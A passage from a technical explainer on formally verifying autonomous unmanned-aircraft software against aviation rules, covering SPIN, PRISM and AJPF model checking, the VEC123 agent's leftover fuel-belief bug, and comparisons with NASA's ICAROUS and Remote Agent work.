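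These faults could remain even if the 2012 proofs were valid, because the proofs relied on definitions that did not match how people in aviation read the rule. Carreño and colleagues had to consult aviation experts to discover the mismatch. This is probably the best available evidence on how to validate a translation. Someone who knows aviation has to check it, because mathematical tests catch contradictions but not misreadings. The Liverpool group interviewed experts for their airmanship requirements and had advice from BAE Systems, but they do not describe an expert review of their formulas against the legal text.

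Formalization can also expose gaps in the law. The US rules cover encounters between two aircraft but not three at once. Geometry also can't determine which rule applies when an aircraft approaches a stationary one, such as a hovering helicopter, because a stationary aircraft has no direction of flight and the encounter is neither head-on nor overtaking. Carreño and colleagues assume that only the general duty to see and avoid other aircraft applies.

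Road law has the same difficulty with vague duties. Sogokon and colleagues describe work by Rizaldi and colleagues on German overtaking rules, one of which forbids a driver to endanger following traffic when changing lanes. Rizaldi and colleagues had to decide what "endangered" meant before they could write it in logic, a step they called "concretisation". Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driving-technology firm Mobileye turned the "reasonable care" that drivers owe each other into five common-sense rules and then into mathematics. Critics objected that the result focuses on whether the automated car would be to blame for a crash rather than on whether a crash happens.

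Sogokon and colleagues compare this with an ordinary driving test, in which the examiner interprets the Highway Code and watches for violations. The examiner can decide what "reasonable care" means in each situation, but whoever writes a formula must decide in advance for every situation the machine will meet, and so does a small part of the work of a court or regulator.

### The wording in force today

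The 2007 regulations no longer govern flying in Britain. Their main successor is *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 923/2012* (2012), the Standardised European Rules of the Air (SERA), which Britain kept in its own law after leaving the European Union. The formulas of 2011 and 2014 therefore translate outdated rules. The Law Commission's *Aviation autonomy final report summary* (2026) describes the current rules as adequate in the short term.

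The head-on rule has hardly changed. In the CAA's *SERA.3210 Right-of-way*, two aircraft approaching head-on "or approximately so" must still turn right if there is danger of collision, but each now alters its "heading" where the 2007 text had "course". Heading is the direction the nose points, while course usually refers to the path over the ground, and the two differ in a crosswind. The new word suits the Liverpool software slightly better, since its flight control system takes commands as headings. The old formulas carry over with the same weaknesses, because "danger of collision" is still undefined.

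Other changes make translation harder. An aircraft that gives way must still pass well clear of the other, but it must now also account for wake turbulence, the disturbed air that an aircraft leaves behind it. How far that air reaches depends on the aircraft and the weather, so a formula would need more than a fixed distance. SERA also requires an aircraft to give way to another when it "is aware" that the other's manoeuvrability is impaired. The belief operator can express that awareness, but the agent would need some way to find out about the impairment.

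The 500 feet rule also remains, in a form closer to the Liverpool formula of 2014, which already excluded take-off and landing. The CAA's *The Skyway Code* (2023), a guide for pilots, tells them not to fly within 500 feet of any person, vessel, vehicle or structure "unless necessary for taking off or landing". But it places the rule among those that protect people and property on the ground, which confirms that the Liverpool group was using it for a purpose it was not written to serve. The right-of-way rule still specifies no distance between aircraft in flight, so anyone who wants to check their separation must first choose a distance.

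## Checking simplified models of the aircraft's decisions

In the Liverpool group's first experiments, in 2011, Webster and colleagues wrote small models by hand of how an unmanned aircraft might make its decisions, and checked them against the three rules on head-on encounters, turns near an aerodrome and permission to taxi. One model was in PROMELA, the language that SPIN reads, and another was for the probabilistic model checker PRISM. The experiments did not involve a program that could fly an aircraft, even in simulation.

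Both models describe a *reactive* agent, which answers each message with a fixed response and does no reasoning about beliefs or goals. Its decision-making consists of rules such as

`IF aircraft_approaching_head_on THEN turn_right`

### Four processes and arbitrary alerts

A PROMELA model consists of processes that run side by side and send each other messages. The Liverpool model has four:

- **The Executive** directs the flight.
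- **The sensor unit** sends it a message when another aircraft approaches head-on, and a second message when that aircraft is no longer a threat.
- **The navigation manager** instructs it to change heading, hold its heading or land.
- **Air traffic control** grants or refuses its request to taxi.

The Executive stores the phase of flight in a variable, `state`, whose values include WaitingAtRamp, TaxiingToRunwayHoldPosition, TakingOff and EmergencyAvoid. Another variable, `direction`, records which way the aircraft is turning. The model has no positions, speeds, engine or autopilot.

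The model has no positions, so the sensor unit and the navigation manager cannot do their usual calculations. Instead, they raise alerts at arbitrary moments. SPIN therefore examines runs in which a head-on alert arrives just after take-off, in the middle of a turn, or not at all.

Webster and colleagues argued that these simplifications did not reduce accuracy, because they wanted to know only whether the Executive obeys the rules according to the information it has. This is a good argument for properties of the form "always". Arbitrary alerts produce many sequences that no real flight would contain, but a rule that holds in all of them must also hold in the realistic ones. However, the model must allow every sequence that could really happen, and it delivers sensor alerts only once the aircraft is airborne. The result therefore doesn't cover another aircraft crossing ahead during taxiing.

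### One run, and the result for all of them

Suppose the modelled aircraft has received its clearance, taxied, taken off and entered normal flight near an aerodrome. The navigation manager reports that it is off course, and the Executive begins a left turn. The sensor unit then sends a head-on alert, and the Executive changes `state` to EmergencyAvoid and `direction` to Right. When the sensor unit reports that the other aircraft has passed, the Executive returns to what it was doing before the alert, turning left.

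The head-on formula allows no reaction time, so a model would fail if objectIsApproaching became true even one step before the turn. The left turns at either end of the run are lawful because no object is approaching then.

Webster and colleagues reported in the conference paper that the model satisfied all three rules. Each check took milliseconds and a few megabytes of memory.

The result covers all possible runs of the model, but it is less impressive than that sounds because the same people wrote the model and the formulas, and the rule quoted above nearly restates the head-on formula. SPIN did confirm that no combination of alerts, navigation messages and clearances interferes with that rule. This is useful because the head-on and aerodrome rules can require turns in opposite directions, and an Executive that resumed its left turn too early would have failed the check.

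### A sensor that misses one aircraft in twenty

The SPIN model assumes that the sensor detects every head-on aircraft. In the technical report, Webster and colleagues dropped that assumption by rebuilding the model in PRISM, where each step can have a probability. They left this experiment out of the conference paper. PRISM lacks PROMELA's message channels and loops, which made the new model harder to write and debug. With a perfect sensor, the PRISM model satisfied the three rules with probability one.

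They then gave the sensor an accuracy of 95%, meaning that it correctly identifies 95% of the head-on aircraft that require evasive action. Leaving out the parts that set the direction and store the old phase, the altered step is

`state=NormalFlight -> 0.95: (state'=EmergencyAvoid) + 0.05: (state'=NormalFlight)`

The mark after `state` indicates its new value. When an aircraft approaches during normal flight, the Executive takes avoiding action with probability 0.95 and otherwise carries on as if nothing were there. The group asked PRISM for the probability that the following formula holds:

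`G (objectIsApproaching ⇒ state = EmergencyAvoid)`

In this model the EmergencyAvoid phase always produces a right turn, so the formula is another way to state the head-on rule. PRISM returned 0.867 for it.

That number is lower than 0.95 because G, "always", covers the whole flight, so a single missed aircraft makes the formula false. Detections are independent in the model, so their probabilities multiply. The figures below illustrate this arithmetic and do not come from the technical report.

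| Head-on encounters in one flight | Probability of reacting to all of them |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.95² ≈ 0.903 |
| 3 | 0.95³ ≈ 0.857 |

PRISM's answer lies between the values for two and three encounters. It is probably an average over modelled flights with different numbers of encounters, but the technical report does not state how often aircraft appear or how long a flight lasts. Both affect the answer as much as the sensor does. With the same sensor, longer modelled flights would give a lower figure, and a flight that met new aircraft forever would be certain to break the rule.

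The technical report describes 0.867 as the share of paths with an approaching aircraft on which the UAS turns right. But the query also counts flights with no encounters as successes, because they satisfy the formula. If the model allows such flights, that share is lower than 0.867.

The assumption that detections are independent is also a strong one. A real sensor may miss several aircraft for the same reason, such as cloud or a dirty lens. In the extreme case, a sensor might work perfectly on 95% of flights and not at all on the rest. At least 95% of flights would then satisfy the rule, however many aircraft they met. The same average accuracy can therefore produce quite different results for a whole flight.

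The group modelled only missed detections. They explained that false alarms matter less for this rule, which is true, since an unnecessary right turn can't break a rule that requires right turns. But it could break the rule on left turns near an aerodrome, or turn the aircraft towards traffic that had posed no threat.

Webster and colleagues thought results like this could help with certification, and cited the limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flying hours. But 0.867 can't be compared directly with that limit, because it is a probability per modelled flight rather than a rate per hour. A missed detection also does not always end in a collision, since the other pilot may turn away in time.

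Suppose, for illustration, that a UAS meets one head-on aircraft in every 1,000 flying hours and that every missed detection causes a collision. A sensor that detects 95% of aircraft would then allow one collision in 20,000 hours, which is 50,000 times the limit of one in a billion hours. To meet the limit, the sensor could miss no more than one aircraft in a million. Real encounter rates and the other pilot's actions would change these numbers a great deal, so a certification case would need evidence for both.

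The PRISM experiment is best understood as a demonstration of the method. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes a more open PRISM model, of a robot that travels between waypoints while its battery drains and it samples radiation. An appendix prints the model, and the probability of entering a forbidden zone is a named parameter, `p_err`. A reader who doubts its value can change it and rerun the calculation, which is not possible with the aircraft experiment's figure of 0.867.

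### From the model to the software

The SPIN result shows that the modelled decision logic is consistent with three formulas. It would also apply to an aircraft's software if that software made the same decisions as the model. Webster and colleagues assumed that a manufacturer would already have established this match by standard methods. They acknowledged that the conclusions "are only as useful as our confidence in the model itself", and that a model of an existing control program (written in the aviation language SPARK Ada, for instance) might be inaccurate and so provide no useful evidence.

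They suggested starting from the model instead and using a formal development method to turn it into code. The manufacturer then has to show that each step from model to code preserves the behaviour, which is demanding but at least well defined.

Some years earlier, NASA had learned the uses and limits of hand-built models through its work on the Remote Agent, a program that controlled the Deep Space 1 spacecraft for a short experiment in 1999. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* describes how Havelund, Lowry and colleagues modelled part of the program in PROMELA in 1997, while it was still in development. They reduced about 3,000 lines of the programming language LISP to a 500-line model. The modelling took about twelve person-weeks and the checking about one. SPIN found five errors, and the developers accepted that testing would not have found them.

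One of the five was a timing fault. A monitoring process checked whether anything had changed and, if nothing had, went to sleep until the next signal. If a change occurred after the check but before the process fell asleep, the process missed the signal and stayed asleep. In May 1999, the Remote Agent stopped responding less than a day after taking control of the spacecraft, because of an error of the same form. This second error was in code the team had not modelled, and more than 300 hours of system-level testing had not revealed it.

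Havelund and colleagues had mostly simplified the code informally, without proving that the model preserved the code's errors. All five errors they found in the model were also in the LISP program, and a programmer could confirm each one by following SPIN's trace through the code. A pass can't be confirmed as quickly, so the Liverpool result, which was a pass, depends much more on the accuracy of its model.

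### Modelling software that already exists

The 2024 NASA study *Preliminary Application of Formal Verification to an Autonomy Architecture for Unmanned Aircraft*, by Humphrey and Muñoz, applied SPIN to ICAROUS, a working prototype that combines separate software modules to fly unmanned aircraft. A module named Cognition decides what the aircraft should do. It contains a *handler* for each task, such as taking off, starting the planned route or landing. Each handler has a priority and a trigger, a condition for starting it. Only one handler runs at a time, and a higher-priority handler displaces a lower-priority one.

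The developers already knew that the handler for the planned route failed to start automatically after take-off, so they had added code to start it manually. Humphrey and Muñoz wanted to find the cause.

They modelled Cognition, the Guidance module that follows the route, and the simulation framework that runs them both. They left out the modules that monitor other traffic and plan paths around forbidden areas. The aircraft has no position in the model, and it takes between one and three time steps, chosen arbitrarily, to reach each waypoint. Unlike the Liverpool group, they had code to follow, so they kept its names and wrote a matching procedure for most of its functions. This makes the model easier to compare with the program.

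They found three errors, one after another, as each repair allowed the model to run further.

| Symptom | Cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| After take-off, the model looped for ever without starting the route | The route handler was waiting for the mission phase "flight", which no part of the model ever set | The take-off handler sets the phase when it finishes |
| The route handler issued the same flight plan repeatedly | Its trigger stayed true, so it started again each time it finished | The handler issues the plan once and then remains active |
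| The route handler never carried out its closing step | When landing took priority, the software marked the handler as done without running that step | The software runs the closing step first |

Humphrey and Muñoz first noticed each error's symptom in a simulated run of the model. They then wrote the expected behaviour in LTL, and SPIN produced a run that violated it. For the second error, the property was that a counter of issued flight plans reaches one and never exceeds it. The fourth version of the model satisfied all these properties.

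Humphrey and Muñoz fixed the flight plan's length at six and tried to prove that the aircraft reaches all its waypoints in order. Although this model was small, SPIN could not complete the search, even with much more memory, so they proved the property only for the last two waypoints.

After the repaired model satisfied every property, they made the same repairs in an experimental version of the real code and ran the developers' 44 integration tests, which check that the modules work together. The code passed 43. The failed test was one of nine that involve the traffic monitor, which the model omits, and they had not yet found the reason for the failure. The Liverpool group could not test their PROMELA model in a comparable way because they had no real control program.

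The ICAROUS study provides stronger evidence about software but none about the Rules of the Air. Its properties concern the program's internal order, such as whether a handler finishes properly, and it could not have tested a right-of-way rule because the model contained no other aircraft. It also made limited use of SPIN, whose main strength is exploring how several processes can interleave. The modelled code runs as a single process, and the only open choices are how many steps the aircraft takes to reach a waypoint or to land. Humphrey and Muñoz planned to use SPIN next on the version of ICAROUS whose modules run at the same time. *Verification driven development of ICAROUS based on automatic reachability analysis* (2017) reports that an earlier formal model had already exposed deadlocks in the architecture and led to changes in its design and source code.

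NASA has also tried checking the running software directly, rather than a model of it. *From Requirements to Autonomous Flight* (Dutle, Munoz and colleagues, 2020) describes tools that turn requirements written in restricted English into monitors, small programs that run inside ICAROUS and check those requirements during flight. However, a monitor covers only the flight in progress and can detect a violation only when it happens.

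Dennis, Fisher and Webster at Liverpool later avoided building the models by hand. In *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification*, they extended AJPF, the group's agent model checker, to generate models for SPIN and PRISM from the agent program itself. These models can differ from the program only if the export tool has an error, so the tool needs checking rather than a person's translation.

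## Checking the agent program itself

The SPIN and PRISM models of 2011 described how an aircraft might make its decisions but could not have controlled one. In the same study, Webster and colleagues rewrote the Executive as a Gwendolen program and checked that program with AJPF. They kept the sensor unit, the navigation manager and air traffic control outside the agent, in Java code they could later replace with a connection to a flight simulator. The agent would stay the same, so nobody would have to show that a hand-written model matched it.

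Dennis, Fisher and Webster (2013), in *Using Agent JPF to Build Models for Other Model Checkers*, argue that checking the agent program itself makes the evidence more valuable to a certification authority, because it concerns "the system that will be deployed, rather than some idealised model". This applies only to the agent, because its surroundings are still a simplified model written by a programmer.

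### A Gwendolen plan, line by line

The 2011 agent has 44 plans. It starts with the beliefs that it is waiting at the ramp and has no direction of travel, and with the goal of running its start-up procedure. The table lists the parts of its plan for a head-on encounter in the order the agent works through them.

| Code | Part of the plan | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `+!p handleObjAppr` | Event | The agent has just taken on the goal of handling an approaching object |
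| `B normalFlight, B direction(D)` | Guard | The agent believes it is in normal flight and has some direction, which the plan calls D |
| `-normalFlight` | Deed | Delete the belief that flight is normal |
| `lock` … `unlock` | Deeds | Carry out everything between these two words as one step |
| `-direction(D), +direction(right)` | Deeds | Replace the old direction with "right" |
| `+emergencyAvoid` | Deed | Add the belief that the aircraft is in emergency avoidance |
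| `+objectIsApproaching` | Deed | Add the belief that an object is approaching |
| `+!p pollAgents` | Deed | Take on the goal of asking the sensor unit for news |

The order of the deeds matters because the agent could briefly violate the head-on formula if the plan added the belief about the object before changing the direction.

A message from the sensor unit triggers a plan that requests a report from the navigation manager. When the report arrives, the agent takes on the goal `makeDecision`, with both messages attached. If the messages are "object approaching" and "change heading", the matching plan has a single deed, handling the approaching object. Avoiding a collision takes priority over navigation only because that plan has no second deed; no line of the program states the priority.

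A program called an interpreter reads the plans, carries them out and keeps track of unfinished deeds. *Model checking agent programming languages* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2011) describes how the interpreter stores each intention as a stack of deeds and records the event that led to each deed. If the top deed is a new goal, the interpreter looks for a plan whose event and guard match, and puts that plan's deeds on the stack. If several plans match, it takes the first by default.

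### Running the interpreter inside Java PathFinder

The Gwendolen interpreter is a Java program, and Java programs run on a *virtual machine*, software that executes their instructions. NASA's Java PathFinder is a virtual machine with an extra ability: it can save the state of a program, follow one continuation, then return to the saved state and try another. AJPF runs the interpreter on this machine. A check proceeds roughly as follows:

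1. The agent asks a subsystem for information. The Java code that stands in for the subsystem has more than one possible answer, such as "object approaching" or "nothing there".
2. Java PathFinder saves the state and supplies the first answer. The interpreter then carries out whatever plans the answer triggers.
3. After each step of the interpreter, AJPF looks up the beliefs that the formula mentions and records whether the agent holds them.
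4. When the run ends or reaches a state that Java PathFinder has already seen, the tool returns to the latest choice with an untried answer.
5. The search stops when AJPF finds a run that violates the formula or when no untried answers remain.

For the head-on formula, AJPF checks only whether the agent's beliefs include `objectIsApproaching` and whether they include `direction(right)`. It builds a graph of states, labels each state with those two truth values, and tests the formula on the graph. One state with an approaching object and no right turn is enough to violate this formula. A formula that contains "eventually" is harder to refute, because AJPF has to find a whole run that ends, or repeats forever, without the required event.

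Java PathFinder saves a great deal of work by not re-exploring states it has already visited. A counter that goes up at every step would make each state look new, so the developers mark such items for Java PathFinder to ignore. They also rule out backtracking in parts of the code, such as the start-up routine, where the order of internal operations does not affect the agent.

AJPF generally tests a formula at the end of each *reasoning cycle*, one full round of the agent's decision-making, so it would not detect a violation that begins and ends within a single cycle. Its formulas also cannot describe one agent's beliefs about another's beliefs, and they have no "next step" operator, because Dennis and colleagues found it hard to define what the next step of such a program is. The 2014 proposal to express the rule about clearing the landing area with a next-step operator would therefore need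 an extension to AJPF or a different tool.

### Three rules and a planted fault

The 2011 agent satisfied the belief formulas for all three rules. Webster and colleagues reported that each check took minutes to hours, compared with milliseconds for the PROMELA model.

They then planted a fault that a programmer might introduce by accident. They gave the plan for "object approaching" and "change heading" a second deed, so that the agent would handle the object and then change its heading. Near an aerodrome, the aircraft would start turning right to avoid the other aircraft and then turn left to get back on course. AJPF found the fault when it checked the head-on formula, because the agent still believed that an object was approaching but no longer believed that its direction was "right".

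This result helps check the formula as well as the tool. An agent that never believed an object was approaching would satisfy the formula trivially, but finding the planted fault shows that AJPF reached states with that belief, at least in the faulty version.

Still, the trial used only one fault, chosen by the people who wrote the formula, and it was exactly the kind of fault the formula describes. A stronger trial would plant many different faults and count how many the formulas detect.

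### The aircraft VEC123

By 2014 the Executive controlled a virtual aircraft with the registration VEC123. Webster and colleagues divided its mission into eleven flight phases: waiting at the ramp, taxiing, holding short of the runway, lining up, being lined up and ready, take-off, cruise, emergency avoidance, approach, landing, and taxiing to the ramp at the destination. The Executive polls the Planner and six other subsystems that provide information about the aircraft and its surroundings.

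Because the Executive polls the other subsystems, its plans have to keep track of which answers it is waiting for. Before it taxis, it needs a fuel level, a position, permission and a route, and it asks for them in that order. After each question it records a belief that it is waiting for the answer, and it continues polling until the answer arrives. The guards of later plans test for these "waiting" beliefs, so much of the program consists of adding and deleting beliefs at the right moment, which is easy to get wrong.

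The article lists 23 properties. The first seven translate rules from the Rules of the Air, and the next fourteen express airmanship. Property 22 is a second version of the 500 feet rule that includes distances, and property 23 concerns beliefs about fuel. The airmanship requirements came from interviews with subject matter experts, but the article does not describe how many experts took part or how their answers became requirements. Webster and colleagues offered the requirements as a representative sample.

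### Airmanship in formulas

Most of the airmanship properties fall into four groups. In the formulas below, A refers to the agent's latest action, G to a goal and I to an intention. The dots stand for the details of an airspace notice.

| Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|
| Keep polling each subsystem | □◇B(exec, polled(fuel)) |
| Check the fuel before each phase | □(A(exec, send(planner, enactRoute, taxi, Num)) ⇒ B(exec, fuel(taxi, level, M))) |
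| Divert when airspace closes | □(B(exec, env(fis, …)) ⇒ ◇B(exec, enactRoute(divert, Num))) |
| Stop pursuing a completed mission | □(B(exec, missionComplete) ⇒ ◇□(¬G(exec, completeMission) ∧ ¬I(exec, completeMission))) |

The polling formula combines "always" and "eventually". At every moment, a poll of the fuel subsystem must either be on record or happen later, so the agent can never stop polling. This works only because the Executive regularly deletes its "polled" beliefs; otherwise a single poll would satisfy the formula for ever. The experts required the commander to pay attention to fuel levels, which also involves acting on them. The formula covers only the polling and doesn't specify how often it must happen.

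The version for the detect-and-avoid sensor has an exception for phases other than cruise and emergency avoidance, when the Executive doesn't poll that sensor:

`□((¬B(exec, flightPhase(cruise)) ∧ ¬B(exec, flightPhase(emergencyAvoid))) ∨ □◇B(exec, polled(das)))`

The second "always" cancels the exception, because it requires polling for the rest of the run once the aircraft has entered cruise, including during the approach and landing. The formula could still hold if the last "polled" belief stayed in the store, or if the runs that AJPF examined ended before the approach. Webster and colleagues list the property among those that held but do not explain why it did.

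The fuel formula requires the agent to hold a belief about the fuel level when it orders the Planner to carry out a taxi route. Two similar formulas cover cruise and approach. None of them requires the fuel to be sufficient, so an agent could satisfy all three while believing its tanks were nearly empty or relying on an old reading. Webster and colleagues assumed that the fuel sensor reports current levels, but the agent can also keep an old belief, as later happened.

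The diversion formula concerns notices from a Flight Information Service, which warns pilots about conditions such as closed airspace. Webster and colleagues' example is a cloud of smoke over north-west England, affecting everything within five nautical miles and up to 10,000 feet. The formula applies to every such notice in the agent's store, whether or not the closure affects the planned route, so the environment subsystem must pass on only the relevant ones.

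The first version requires only a belief at the end that a diversion is under way, so an agent could satisfy it with a diversion unrelated to the smoke. A second, stronger version requires the Executive to request a diversion that takes account of the notice, then receive a route, then order the Planner to follow it.

Webster and colleagues required the agent to stop trying to complete a mission once it is finished. A human pilot would not need to be told this, but they included it because nothing about a program can be taken as obvious. A second property requires the agent to keep its goal until it believes the mission is complete. They admitted that this is strict, because the agent cannot give up on a mission that has become impossible, even though a competent pilot sometimes would.

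The names in these formulas don't always match the printed program. One formula forbids a goal called `completeMission`, but the program calls it `missionComplete`. If the names are taken literally, the agent never has the forbidden goal, so the property holds trivially. The fuel formulas contain `fuel(taxi, level, M)`, whereas the program stores beliefs such as `fuel(level, 200, 2)`. The names may just have been tidied for the article's readers, but an auditor would have to compare the formulas given to AJPF with the program it ran.

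### The fuel belief that stayed behind

After trying VEC123 in a simulated encounter with another aircraft, the group checked the agent against its list of properties. Most held and some did not. The article follows one failure from start to finish, the failure of property 23:

`□(B(exec, fuel(level, L, N)) ⇒ ◇¬B(exec, fuel(level, L, N)))`

L is the fuel level and N is the number of the message that reported it. The formula means that whenever the Executive believes a fuel report, it eventually deletes that belief. Otherwise, the next report would leave it with two fuel levels, only one of them correct, and it might approve a route that the aircraft didn't have enough fuel to fly.

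AJPF reported a violation on 12 September 2012, after 5 minutes 41 seconds and 28 states. The report showed that the property had failed but not why, so the group repeated the check in "verbose mode", which prints the agent's beliefs, goals and intentions at every stage. The state that caused the error contained these three beliefs:

- `fuel(level, 200, 2)`: the tanks hold 200 litres, according to the second fuel message.
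- `location(sumburgh)`: the aircraft is at Sumburgh, its destination.
- `flightPhase(waitingAtRamp)`: it is parked.

A fuel belief remained after the mission ended. The plans for approach and landing were correct, though they were suspected first because the Executive last checks its fuel after touchdown. One plan requests the fuel level, the next requests the position, and a third sends both to the Planner with a request for a taxi route, then deletes the fuel belief.

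The group then went through the rest of the program and found that the Executive receives a fuel level at three points: when it plans its taxi at the start, when it plans the approach, and when it plans its taxi to the ramp at the end. It deleted the belief at the second and third points but not at the first.

The surviving belief was nevertheless from the second message. The article does not comment on this, but the way plans work suggests an explanation. A plan that deletes a fuel belief removes whichever one matched its guard. If the store holds two, a later plan could remove the older belief and leave the newer one. The Executive also sends the Planner the fuel level from the matched belief, which could be out of date.

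The repair was a single deed, `-fuel(level, F, N)`, which deletes the fuel level from the Executive. The group added it to the plan that runs before departure, once the Executive has its taxi route. This plan sends the fuel level to the Planner in a request for the main route, after which the Executive no longer needs it.

| | First check | Check after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Property violated | No errors detected |
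| Time | 5 min 41 s | 1 h 58 min 46 s |
| New states | 28 | 365 |
| Times the checker backtracked | 0 | 625 |
| Java instructions executed | 564 million | 1.69 billion |

The second check finished the next day. It took about twenty times as long because a checker can stop at the first bad run but must examine every run to report a pass. The successful check covered relatively few states in two hours because the agent program runs in an interpreter, and the check executed about 4.6 million Java instructions for every new state.

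Simulated flights had not revealed the error because the aircraft always carried enough fuel for the scenario. Webster and colleagues describe a flight that had not been simulated but might have exposed it, in which VEC123 is minutes from Sumburgh without enough fuel to land and relies on an old belief that it has plenty.

AJPF found the violation in the first run it tried, with zero backtracks. The error was therefore not confined to a rare combination of events, and it may well have been present in any simulated mission that ran to the end. It had no visible effect on the aircraft's flight, and nobody was checking for leftover beliefs. A small program that logged the agent's beliefs during a complete simulated mission might also have caught it. Exhaustive search mattered more in the second check, which showed that no run in the modelled environment leaves a fuel belief behind for ever.

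Even that result does not fully address the safety concern behind it. An agent that deleted each fuel report only after the next one arrived would satisfy property 23, but it would believe two fuel reports for a while each time. Checking that the agent never believes two fuel reports at once would address the danger directly.

### Assumptions behind the results

The main proofs of 2014 cover only the Executive's decisions. Webster and colleagues assumed that the rest of the aircraft works correctly, meaning that the sensors are accurate, the Planner's routes are valid, and the flight control system never responds to an order to taxi by taking off.

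As with the PROMELA model, the environment must also allow every sequence of messages that could really occur. This is especially important for the "eventually" formulas. The Executive can divert around smoke only if the Planner answers its request. If the real Planner could fail to answer but the Java version always answers, AJPF would pass a program that might wait forever in flight.

The checker must also be correct. In 2013, Dennis and colleagues acknowledged "a much weaker level of assurance" for AJPF's temporal-logic algorithm than for SPIN's, which had been used for decades. They had, however, tested theirs against well-known pitfalls. A mistake in the list of items for Java PathFinder to ignore could also cause the tool to treat two different states as the same and skip part of the search. Webster and colleagues accepted that AJPF would need tool qualification before a regulator could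 rely on its results.

AJPF checks a program as AJPF's own interpreter runs it, so the results may not hold when a different interpreter runs the program. The agent language GOAL, for example, already had an interpreter, and the developers of AJPF wrote a second one. In 2011, Dennis and colleagues acknowledged that they had not proved the second interpreter followed GOAL's published rules. This is less of a problem for Gwendolen, because the language grew out of the design of AJPF's interpreter toolkit and the same interpreter can run the agent in operation.

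Some of the code that AJPF checks differs from the code that runs in normal operation. The MCAPL Project, which maintains AJPF and Gwendolen, describes in its code repository a folder of alternative versions of some methods and classes, used only to make model checking faster. Anyone who claims that AJPF has checked the same code used in flight would need to show that these replacements behave like the originals.

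### AJPF and Gwendolen since the aircraft study

Speed was one reason for exporting models from AJPF to SPIN. In 2013, Dennis and colleagues timed this combination on a Gwendolen agent that coordinates four satellites, using six formulas of increasing length. For the fifth, AJPF alone took 9 minutes 22 seconds and the combination took 8 minutes 37 seconds. For the sixth, AJPF ran out of stack memory, while the combination finished in 9 minutes 13 seconds. SPIN ran for only 22 seconds of that, so nearly all the time was spent running the agent program to build the graph. Building the graph once and checking many properties on it would save more time.

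The same paper exported a simple aircraft agent to PRISM. Its radar detected a possible collision 90% of the time, and PRISM calculated a 90% probability that the aircraft would take evasive action when it needed to. In a fuller version, with take-off procedures and a navigation manager that issued instructions at random, the probability fell to 30%, because the aircraft often landed or changed heading instead. These figures depend on invented probabilities and don't measure how a real aircraft would behave.

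AJPF, Gwendolen and the interpreter toolkit now form a package called MCAPL (Model Checking Agent Programming Languages). *The MCAPL Framework including the Agent Infrastructure Layer an Agent Java Pathfinder* (Dennis, 2018) describes the package in a peer-reviewed journal of open-source software. The seventh archived version, *The MCAPL Framework* (2024), came out from the University of Manchester in July 2024 and lists its development status as "Active". It includes a variant of Gwendolen for systems that combine an agent with continuous control, such as an autonomous aircraft.

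Researchers have also used the tools outside aviation. MCAPL's publication list includes work on convoys of road vehicles, nuclear waste and robots that make ethical choices, as well as a 2023 Cambridge University Press book by Dennis and Fisher, *Verifiable Autonomous Systems*. A 2024 paper applies the tools to agents that limit the personal data they collect. Two 2023 papers concern agents that update their own plans and their descriptions of what their actions do. Such agents pose a new difficulty for this kind of proof, because a result about one set of plans does not automatically apply after the agent changes them.

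Researchers outside the project have criticised AJPF's speed. *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024), which concerns a different agent language, cites a comparison in which SPIN took 65 seconds and AJPF took 9 hours to verify the same property. The paper also raises the question of whether AJPF's interpreters are faithful to the languages they run.

*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) still recommends a BDI agent because a model checker can verify its decisions, and it gives Gwendolen and AJPF as the example. It notes that checking happens before operation, so it does not slow the agent down. It also suggests translating the formulas into ordinary language so people without training in logic could compare them with the requirements. For VEC123, that would have let the experts who supplied the airmanship requirements see that "pay attention to fuel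 levels" had become a requirement to keep polling a sensor.

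## Adding distances and comparing the result with flight simulation

The main 2014 proofs could not test a 500-foot limit because the Java code around the agent sent messages about an intruder but stored no position for either aircraft. The group's first formula for the 500 feet rule therefore covered only the agent's reaction to a sensor alert.

Webster and colleagues added positions and speeds to check the distance itself. They call a model made only of sensor messages *implicit* and one with physical quantities *explicit*. They published an explicit model of a single encounter in 2012 and discussed it at greater length in the 2014 article.

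### One intruder, head-on

Webster and colleagues based the explicit model on a head-on encounter recorded in their flight simulator, in which the unmanned aircraft turned right to avoid the intruder and then left to resume its route. They noted the unmanned aircraft's heading before, between and after the two turns, and the time between the turns. They then wrote a simpler Java version of the encounter, which moves the aircraft according to their headings and speeds. Both aircraft stay at the same constant altitude, and the intruder never changes course. When the modelled sensor reports the intruder 20,000 feet away, the Executive starts the avoidance manoeuvre and the unmanned aircraft turns right by 10.6 degrees. It turns back left once the intruder is out of the sensor's range.

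The group also cut the Executive down to the plans it needs for detect and avoid. The 2012 version had 23 plans, so the result applies to a smaller program than the one that flew complete missions. It does not rule out, for instance, that waiting for a fuel report could delay the turn.

### Property 22 and the sensor's range

With distances in the model, the 500 feet rule becomes a short formula, property 22 in the 2014 list:

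`□¬B(exec, separationUnsafe)`

The property checked is that the Executive never believes separation is unsafe. Webster and colleagues define "separationUnsafe" as true exactly when the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart, and the environment adds this belief "only in the event" that they are. The proof also depends on the environment adding the belief *whenever* the distance falls below 500 feet. Java code that never added it would pass the check even if the aircraft collided. The definition suggests that the group's code met both conditions, but an auditor would have to confirm it.

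AJPF first verified the property for a sensor that detects aircraft at 20,000 feet. Webster and colleagues then varied the sensor's range from 5,096 to 6,096 metres, or roughly 16,700 to 20,000 feet, in steps of one metre. They did this with one line of Java:

`sensorRange = (double) Verify.getInt(5096, 6096);`

This command makes the model checker try every whole number between the two limits. In ordinary execution, the command returns one of them at random. The property held for all 1,001 values.

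### 1,129 feet in the model, 820 in the simulator

The result is useful only if the modelled aircraft moves like a real one. The group had no real aircraft, so they compared the model with their simulator. Its flight dynamics came from FLIGHTLAB, a commercial simulation package, which ran an existing model of a light aircraft. Cameron and colleagues connected FLIGHTLAB to the X-Plane flight simulator for terrain and to a modified air traffic control game for other traffic.

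Webster and colleagues compared the closest distance between the aircraft in each version of the encounter, with detection at 20,000 feet.

| Version | How the aircraft turns | Closest approach | Difference from FLIGHTLAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Java model | Instantly | 1,129 feet | 309 feet |
| Revised Java model | At 0.83 degrees a second | 929 feet | 109 feet |
| FLIGHTLAB simulation | Gradually, by banking | 820 feet | n/a |

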